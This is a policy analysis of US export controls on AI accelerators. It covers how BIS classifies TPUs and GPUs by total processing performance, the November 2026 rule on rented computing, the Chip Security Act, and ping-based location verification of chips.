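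For custom accelerators, remote use matters more than smuggling, at least for now, because most outsiders reach them by renting. A July 2026 report accused Google and OpenAI of selling AI technology to blacklisted Chinese companies, and Google pointed to its "strong protections" (Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*). Google runs its models on both TPUs and GPUs, so a customer of its AI services may be using TPUs without anyone exporting a chip.

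For a regulator, a hyperscaler's advantage over a small data-centre operator in Malaysia is that it keeps billing records for every customer and already monitors its machines. The billing records identify whoever signed the contract, but if that is a newly registered subsidiary, they may not identify its parent company.

### Chinese accelerators

Chip tracking also misses accelerators that Chinese companies design and sell in China, because these sales produce no US company invoices or export filings. The table shows 2025 shipments to the Chinese market, using figures from the Chinese news site Guancha.cn as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

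| Supplier | Chips shipped in 2025 | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20.3% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 6.6% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4.0% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 2.9% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 2.9% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2.1% |
| All others | About 248,000 | About 6% |

Suppliers other than Nvidia and AMD shipped about 1.6 million chips, roughly two-fifths of the total, though other counts differ. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's share for the year at 40%, while Guancha put it at 55%.

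Unit counts exaggerate China's computing power even more than they exaggerate Google's. Epoch AI estimates that China had legally imported or made a total of a little over 1 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by the end of 2025. Either the shipment count of 4 million chips for 2025 alone is too high, or those chips averaged less than a third of an H100's speed. Many of the Nvidia chips were models that the company had weakened to comply with export rules.

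Output is nevertheless rising quickly. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally, according to Epoch AI. Huawei shipped four times as many chips in 2025 as it made in 2024, though the later figure may cover more models. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026 and to take nearly 90% of the domestic market. Growth at that rate from the 1.6 million above would bring their shipments to about 3 million chips and the total market to 3.3 million, a sixth smaller than in 2025. Chinese chips would then make up for only part of the fall in Nvidia's sales.

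Tom's Hardware doubts that the factories can produce much more. Revenue at SMIC, China's main advanced foundry, grew 36% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers every kind of chip. High-bandwidth memory is scarcer still. Huawei has relied on stocks of older memory from Samsung and is moving to its own designs, while the Chinese memory maker CXMT was only preparing to produce a more modern type in late 2026.

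TrendForce also expects Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent to use more of their own chips, for the same reasons of cost and fit as Google and Amazon. These chips will be the hardest for the US government to track. It can order Google to report how many TPUs it has, but it can't order Alibaba to do so, and has to infer Alibaba's total from foundry capacity and memory supplies.

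## Legal texts: which chips the rules count

US export law covers TPUs and Trainium chips on the same terms as Nvidia's GPUs, because it defines a controlled chip by its computing power, not its maker or type. Since 19 November 2026 it has also covered much of the remote rental that BIS, the agency that writes the rules, had not regulated. Export rules work less well when a cloud company ships its own custom accelerators to its own foreign data centre, because they rely on a seller checking a buyer and the company is both.

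### The test in control number 3A090

BIS lists goods that may need an export licence and gives each kind a control number. AI chips are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. BIS introduced 3A090 in October 2022 but soon learned that some chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It therefore rewrote the test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the thresholds from that rule still apply.

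The main measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (one multiplication and one addition), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers' datasheets count each step as two operations, so TPP is the advertised teraflops times the number of bits. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. For example, a chip that reached 1,000 teraflops at 8 bits and 3,000 at 4 bits would have a TPP of 12,000, not 8,000. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, but BIS disregards the higher speeds that makers advertise for this.

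The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. If the rules limited only TPP, a company could link together many small chips that each fall under the limit. The density test covers small chips efficient enough to make this worthwhile.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
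| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip's intended use matters only below a TPP of 4,800. Below that figure, both paragraphs exclude chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as most processors for games and laptops. A chip that a cloud company designs for its data centres does not qualify for this exclusion, even if the company never markets it.

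The next table applies the test to five chips.

| Chip | Peak speed | TPP | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 teraflops at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3A090.a |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 4,614 teraflops at 8 bits | 36,912 | 3A090.a |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 teraflops at 8 bits | 10,392 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU 8i, for inference | 10,100 teraflops at 4 bits | 40,400 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU v5e | About a fifth of an H100 | About 3,170 | 3A090.a or 3A090.b |

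Four of the five chips are well above 4,800, so neither density nor purpose affects how the rules classify them. The law has no separate category for inference chips, so the TPU 8i counts for more than twice as much as an H100. Only the small v5e's classification depends on density. If its silicon covers less than about 535 square millimetres, its density is above 5.92 and it falls under paragraph a. If the area is larger, it falls under paragraph b, because chip factories cannot print a single piece of silicon big enough to bring its density below 1.6.

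Exporters normally classify their own products, and outsiders may have little to check the classification of a captive chip against. For example, AWS's chip page gives a mistaken speed for Trainium3, and anyone who relied on it would calculate a TPP of about 20 and conclude that the chip needs no licence anywhere.

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools. A chip remains covered inside a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A TPU shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need US permission even if it never enters the United States.

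A chip's classification determines only whether the licensing rules apply. How BIS treats an application depends on the chip's performance, its destination and its user. In January 2026 BIS began to consider some sales to China and Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples. Trainium3 would also be under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,100 (based on 2,517 teraflops at 8 bits) and memory bandwidth of 4,900 gigabytes a second, but Amazon would still have to meet the other conditions. Ironwood is far over the TPP limit.

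This opening may not last. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported in December that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 in China and that Congress was close to tightening the law.

### Rented computing under the November 2026 rule

For years BIS advised that a company renting out computing power does not send the customer any goods, software or technology, so the service, unlike a chip shipment, falls outside the export regulations. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

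BIS changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, though BIS will take public comments until 19 January 2027. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order requires the term.

The core of the rule is a new licence requirement for sending a covered chip or server to a data centre in any foreign country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export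 Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the whole group "Restricted Countries".

Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved. It counts only the computing power that companies from Restricted Countries receive, so a huge data centre that rents them a few racks stays below the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer over several sites, because BIS adds up "linked data centres", which are separate sites whose networks let them share resources and work as one, even if the links are purely digital.

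The requirement continues after delivery. Suppose a Japanese operator owns 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them, about 7.9 million TPP, to a Chinese company. The operator needs no licence under this provision. If it then raises the contract to 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, it must get a licence first, because BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" even though no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement applies to anyone who holds the hardware, even if they had no part in importing it.

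Exporters must also obtain information about the checks a foreign data centre makes on its clients, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble as extending this duty to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. That could matter as much to a cloud company selling AI services as to one renting out chips.

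The requirement has one exemption by use, for computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop. The exporter must file a report with BIS to qualify, and systems that generate new content are not exempt. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS has said that it will judge applications case by case, but according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) it has not explained what factors it will consider or what happens to data centres whose applications are still pending when the 90 days end.

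The rule also now requires a licence to ship covered chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. This brings the number of countries subject to such a requirement to about 45. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as BIS gets a monthly report on the shipments.

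### Whether BIS can regulate rental at all

Lawyers disagree about how much of this BIS has the authority to do. The export control statute lets BIS regulate the movement of goods, software and technology, and renting out a chip moves none of them. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over access through cloud services. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026), but it has not become law. An earlier version also passed the House but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). BIS has gone ahead without the new law, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the agency has authority for every part of the rule.

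BIS argues that the new control extends one it already had. Since late 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to ship covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a Restricted Country, wherever the chips go. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS says this always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. It advises violators to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this reading as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing and many companies in the region believed that rental was legal.

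The dispute affects how far a government can rely on the rule to oversee cloud services. The duties that apply at shipment have a firm legal basis, because a chip does cross a border. The claim that a new rental contract is a "transfer" of chips that stay in place is much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Even if that claim failed, BIS could refuse an uncooperative data centre any more chips, a threat that would worry any operator planning to expand.

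### The threshold converted into chips

Relatively few modern chips are enough to reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. The table shows how many of each chip it takes, calculated by dividing the threshold by the chip's TPP. The figure for the average TPU that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 is based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
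|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | About 3,170 | About 3,800 |
| Trainium2 | 10,392 | About 1,150 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | About 760 |
| Ironwood | 36,912 | About 325 |
| Average TPU shipped, third quarter of 2026 | About 39,600 | About 300 |
| TPU 8i | 40,400 | About 300 |

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, gives a rounder figure of 750 H100s or H200s. At 600 watts each, 325 Ironwoods draw about 0.2 megawatts, a small fraction of the power a modern data centre uses. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour, which would put the cost of running all 325 for a year at about $3 million.

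At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.4 × 10^25 in a year of continuous running. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of the peak, which would give about 8 × 10^24. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so a Chinese company could approach that level in a year without anyone needing a licence under the rental provision. The 12 million TPP threshold is still stricter than its predecessor in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which never came into force. According to WilmerHale, that rule allowed low-volume orders of more than twice that size without a licence.

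Counting chips is therefore no longer enough to tell whether a data centre complies. A thousand Trainium2s rented to a Chinese company are within the limit, while 400 Ironwoods are over it. An operator that replaces 700 rented H100s with 700 Ironwoods goes from 11.1 million TPP to 25.8 million. Inspectors need to know the model of every chip as well as the quantity. The permitted number will also shrink with each new generation unless BIS raises the threshold.

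Foreign governments could make a similar mistake. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia takes "GPU" literally, a data centre using only TPUs would not have to disclose its chip imports. Its power use would not show how much computing capacity it had, because chips differ so much in computing per watt.

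TPP makes different chips comparable by arithmetic speed, but it doesn't account for memory. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 despite having more memory, so two data centres at the legal limit can serve very different numbers of users.

The rule also appears to let a customer split its demand among unrelated suppliers. BIS adds up linked sites, but ten independent operators that each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company would each be below the threshold. If the customer joined the sites into one cluster, the sites might count as linked, and each operator would need to know what the others were doing. Joining them would be hard for training, in which chips constantly exchange results, but separate inference requests can run at different sites without any link.

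### Duties of foundries and chip designers

A foundry cannot easily tell whether a customer's design falls under 3A090, as BIS explained in its January 2025 rule. The foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and the file may not reveal the finished chip's performance anyway. A customer can also order modest dies and have another company package several into one powerful chip. BIS added that companies in China had persistently used intermediaries and shell companies to get around its controls.

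BIS's answer was to base the rule on facts that a foundry can check for itself, such as the production process and the number of transistors. Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that any logic chip made at the 16- or 14-nanometre level or below falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Packaging companies face the same presumption. BIS provided three ways to overcome it:

1. An "approved" designer ordered the chip. Approved designers have applied to BIS, passed a review by a government committee and appear on a published list.
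2. An "authorized" designer ordered it. Authorized designers are not on the list but meet set criteria, including headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States.
3. The foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has few enough transistors, with 30 billion as the basic limit.

The November 2026 rule generally closes the transistor route to designers that are not approved or authorized if they are located in, or have an ultimate parent from, China, other countries of concern or the five newly licensed countries. A separate new provision requires a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so an Israeli AI chip startup without approved status faces immediate disruption.

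Within days, TSMC put shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (2026). An unnamed source expected delays for many chip developers, including makers of smartphone processors and car chips. The presumption for 16- and 14-nanometre chips dates from 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. The November change reduced the number of designers who can escape it.

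These provisions have little effect on the largest custom chip programmes. The list of approved designers that BIS published in January 2025 already included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Broadcom and Marvell, and a foundry can fill their orders without attesting to anything about the chip. BIS also designed its reporting requirements mainly around newer customers, who seemed more likely to divert chips. The US government therefore learns a lot about unfamiliar designers from the foundry rules, but little new about how many TPUs or Trainium chips exist.

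### The Chip Security Act

The November rule relies on exporters and data centres to report truthfully where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify chips' locations. On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved including the bill in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). His was the last approval the bill needed to enter the final package. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip sales, and the Match Act, which would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

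As of 5 December, Congress had not published the text of the final package, and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's sources expected the text within days and said that the three bills had changed very little in the negotiations. Congress has passed the NDAA every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. A day before Scott's decision became public, one advocate for the bills put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at no more than 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), but that estimate now looks too low. Chip legislation has been removed from the NDAA late before, though, as in 2025, when Nvidia led a successful campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given US companies priority access to AI chips.

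The most recent published text is the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product that is exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether the product has gone illegally to a forbidden destination. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the requirement would have to be in place by late December 2027, about when Amazon plans to start selling Trainium.

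The bill introduced in May 2025 defined covered products by control number, with 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers. If the final text keeps that definition, an exported TPU would need a mechanism just as an exported GPU would. Under the 2025 bill, licensed exporters would also have to notify BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user, or had been tampered with.

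A "mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the committee's text expressly includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Location checks that time signals to and from a chip are another option. Commerce would choose among them, and one would be enough. For a company like Google, Commerce could therefore meet the requirement by having the company's foreign data centres inventoried, without any change to the TPU.

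Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection is sound, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly filled a site with dummy servers for inspectors. Rehman also considers the one-year maximum too long, although Commerce could act sooner.

The chip industry has the opposite complaint. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman. He compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The comparison has some force for chips that customers buy, since a foreign buyer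 may prefer chips that the US government cannot locate. It is weaker for custom accelerators, because most foreign customers rent them from an American company that already knows where they are. The feasibility complaint also applies less to audits, which need no new technology.

### When one company is designer, owner and operator

Export law places duties on whoever moves a chip, each time it moves. An Ironwood chip on its way to a Google data centre in Singapore may pass from TSMC to a packaging company, to Broadcom, to a server builder and then to Google. Each company that sends it across a border has to comply. Google is the customer in the early stages and may be both sender and recipient in the last.

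What a US cloud company needs in order to ship its own chips to its own foreign site depends on the country.

| Destination | Requirement for the shipment |
|---|---|
| Countries outside the licensed group, such as Japan | No licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No licence, but a monthly report to BIS |
| United Arab Emirates | A licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, or none if BIS has pre-approved the recipient and all end users |
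| The other licensed countries | A licence, unless an exception applies |

In all of these places, the company also needs a licence if the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from Restricted Countries. WilmerHale stresses that the rule makes no exception for data centres run by US companies. If Google's Singapore site started renting 400 Ironwoods to a Chinese company, Google would need a licence even though the original shipment needed none.

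The law therefore covers captive chips, but its usual checks do little when the seller and the operator are the same company. When Nvidia sells to a Malaysian operator, Nvidia has to ask who the operator's clients are, and a refusal to answer counts against the sale. When Google ships to its own subsidiary, Google both asks and answers that question. Google has the billing records, so it cannot claim ignorance, and a violation is easier to prove once someone looks. But no second company has a legal reason to look, and BIS would depend on an audit, a whistleblower or Google's own report.

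The monthly reports for the five countries may be the rule's most useful part for counting custom accelerators. According to National Law Review, they must state the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, control number, product name, TPP, quantity and date. For those countries, Google or Amazon would have to give BIS the figures that Epoch AI had to infer from satellite data and revenue reports. The reports will not cover chips shipped to Japan or Germany, or the much larger number that stay in the United States.

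The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a fuller count. Under its most favourable licence for cloud companies, a US company would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. To show compliance, it would have had to add up the computing power of all its GPUs and custom accelerators. The November rule formally rescinds that system and replaces the limits on a company's worldwide computing power with the narrower check on who uses it.

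Sales to outsiders are closer to what the law was meant to cover, but the exemption for American recipients depends on where the recipient is headquartered, not on who will use the chips. If Google sold a TPU system to Anthropic for a site in Malaysia, the sale would need only a report. Selling the same system to a Malaysian cloud company would need a licence, even if that company served only American clients.

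The largest gap is chips that never leave the United States. The November rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a TPU in Oregon, even if a Chinese company rents it from Shanghai. Most captive chips probably fall outside the rule for the same reason. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign access to these chips.

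## Trials of location verification

Nvidia can now tell roughly where its newest GPUs are running, and it plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use this feature. Demonstrations of location verification on AI chips have so far used Nvidia's GPUs. To have its location verified, a TPU, Trainium or Maia chip would need some way to prove its identity to someone other than its designer. For custom accelerators that stay in their designers' data centres, a government would probably learn more from spot checks against an inventory than from location signals, and at lower cost.

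### How a signal check works

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is close. The check has four steps:

1. A "landmark", a server whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its own circuits and sends back the signature.
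3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key that the chip's maker registered for that chip.
4. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The greatest possible distance between a chip and a landmark is d = v × t / 2, where t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the figure given in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. A round trip of 20 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 20 / 2 = 2,000 kilometres of the landmark.

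Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the export papers place the chip in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre, and a 20-millisecond reply would rule it out. But radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a 20-millisecond reply by radio could come from almost 3,000 kilometres away. The verifier can rule out Shenzhen even then by requiring a reply within 5 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 750 kilometres by radio. A chip in Johor should be able to reply in a few milliseconds.

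The signature matters as much as the timing, because without it any computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. Relaying the challenge to a chip in another country does not help a smuggler, because the trip there and back lengthens the response time.

Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Network congestion adds time, and so does signing the reply, with each millisecond of signing adding 100 kilometres to the radius of the circle where the chip could be. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little about its location. An owner could deliberately slow the replies, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that the circle might then cover the whole globe, which would itself be a reason to investigate.

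The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came within about 1.5 milliseconds, including the time for signing.

### Other ways to find a chip

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared three families of methods in 2024. The precision figures in the table come from its *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024).

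| Method | How it works | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | The device works out its own position and reports it | 3–100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, which may not reach indoors anyway |
| Nearby transmitters | The device reports which phone masts or wifi routers it can detect | 50–500 metres | Relies on insecure public networks and usually needs an antenna on the chip |
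| Signal delay | Landmarks time the device's signed replies | 10–1,000 kilometres | Imprecise, and needs landmarks in many places |

IAPS preferred the least precise method because it is the hardest to fake. A regulator enforcing export controls mostly needs to know which country a chip is in, and locating it to within several hundred kilometres is often enough. IAPS expected the method to deter most smugglers but not a government with advanced technical means.

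Verifiers can narrow a chip's possible location by assuming that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds, which are slower than light in fibre. But a smuggler with an unusually direct private line could then seem closer than he is. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) tested a system designed to stay accurate when some participants lie about their measurements. It located internet addresses, not AI chips, to within 100 kilometres across much of its coverage area, with a focus on the United States. That accuracy would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Vietnam from China.

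### Remote attestation

The signed reply is a simple case of remote attestation, in which a device proves to a distant party what it is and what software it runs. Similarly, a mobile phone sends a unique number when it joins a network, and the network can refuse a phone whose number is on a list of stolen devices.

An AI chip needs stronger proof of identity than a number, which anyone can copy. Its maker puts a different secret key in each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, a protected part of it calculates a digital fingerprint of the firmware. The chip then signs that fingerprint together with a random number from the verifier. The verifier can confirm that the chip is genuine, identify it, and check whether its firmware matches an approved version.

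Nvidia built attestation into the H100, its first GPU with full support for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the owner of the machine. Banks and hospitals wanted to check a rented GPU before sending it private data, so the feature had a commercial purpose before anyone proposed it for export controls. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows how a customer checks a whole H100 server. The software confirms that every GPU is in secure mode, that the switches linking the GPUs have the right settings, and that the parts are arranged as expected.

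Companies other than Nvidia can run such checks. According to Intel (2026), its Trust Authority service verifies H100s and B200s and the virtual machine that uses them in a single procedure. But the service relies on Nvidia's own verification service to check the GPUs. A government that used attestation for export control would similarly depend on Nvidia to identify the genuine keys, unless it required Nvidia to hand over a list of them.

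Attestation alone does not show where a chip is, because an H100 can produce the same valid signature in Shenzhen as in Texas. It has to be combined with the timing check, and both depend on the chip's secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could impersonate the chip. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the processor itself and very hard to remove without highly specialised tools.

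Researchers are also looking for a chip identity that can't be copied. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) tried to recognise individual GPUs by small physical differences instead of a stored key, so far only in small-scale tests. Firmware is another weak point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 appears to have protection against reinstalling old firmware, but judges it probably not secure enough, so a strong scheme may need new chips. The same study rated simple ping-based tracking as highly feasible, with two to four years of work.

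### The demonstrations on Nvidia GPUs

The first demonstrations used H100s and landmarks hosted in existing data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the experimenters ran the landmark software on Google Cloud Run, a service for renting small amounts of computing in Google's data centres. The H100 signed its replies with its existing attestation feature. The demonstration showed that the existing parts work together without hardware changes. It provides much less evidence about how well the system would resist a smuggler, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls the prototype rudimentary.

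Nvidia later built its own location verification software. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had shown customers an optional update that could indicate which country a GPU was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software times messages between the GPU and servers that Nvidia runs. It also lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs' performance, which gives them their own reason to install it. TRT World reports that Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than earlier generations.

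An optional tool does little to stop smuggling, because smugglers will not install it. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This will be the first large test to include customers who did not volunteer. However, Nvidia will receive the results, and it earns money from the sales it would be checking.

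### What a network of landmarks would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That now looks too low for a worldwide system. Transformer later attributed to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The estimates may differ in scope, since the first was for a system that required no new hardware on the chips and focused on keeping them out of a few restricted countries.

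The higher figure, $12.5 million a year, comes to about $4 a year for each of the 3 million Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025, each of which costs more than $30,000. Renting space on existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, would cost even less.

Staff would probably be the larger expense. BIS or another body would need people to keep records of where each chip belongs, find out why some chips do not respond, and visit sites that look suspicious.

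### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found ping-based verification and physical inspections the most feasible. Other forms of geolocation, inventory software, video inspections and inspections in which owners post chips to the inspector were less robust.

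CSET recommends using a central ping system to produce leads and inspectors to follow them up. Pings become cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grows. CSET describes the cost of location verification as feasible but not trivial, and concludes that verification would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive.

A failed check is a more useful lead when few legitimately located chips also fail. Suppose that 1 million exported chips must respond once a month, that 10,000 of them have been smuggled to China and do not respond, and that 2% of the others do not respond because they are in storage or under repair. About 29,800 chips would then fail the check, and a third of those would be smuggled, compared with 1% of all exported chips. An inspector who started with shipments in which whole racks had stopped responding would find a higher share of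 smuggled chips.

In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that location checks would separate exported chips that very likely had not been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not make that distinction at the time. The method works only if owners are required to respond, because a missing response is not suspicious if they are allowed to ignore the checks.

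CSET is more cautious about location verification than earlier advocates. It says the approach has significant shortcomings that limit its net value and have received too little attention. It therefore advises BIS to let each responsible company choose its method at first, and to decide after a test period whether to require a particular one.

Another recommendation is that one organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. For example, Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). If both statements are right, the chips came through another seller, and a record of Nvidia's own customers would not have shown where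 they went.

CSET also wants a BIS-certified third party to run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest. Nvidia's system does not meet this condition. The conflict would be greater with a captive chip, since Google or Amazon would be checking its own compliance.

### The dispute over feasibility

For much of 2025, Nvidia argued that it could not track its chips, but it has since done so. According to Freedom Bunker, former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that Nvidia had said tracking would require entirely new technology and would be easy to fool even then. Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that tracking would make chips easier to hack.

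In a joint letter in July 2025, CCIA and other industry groups asked that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the industry's own engineers evaluate the options before Congress wrote any requirement into law. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), whose members include Nvidia, complained about untested and possibly infeasible mechanisms and added that a rushed law could damage trust in American chips.

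In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), Hoefer argued that tracking would impose large costs on trusted US companies and do little to stop Chinese developers. He preferred better checks on customers, closer supervision of resellers and monitoring of cloud services.

Supporters replied that most of the technology already existed. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, expected the update to take Nvidia fairly little work because the chips already had the hardware to communicate. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, cites the H100 prototypes and Nvidia's admission that it was technically feasible to develop a way to report limited data, including location. It also notes that the bill rules out kill switches.

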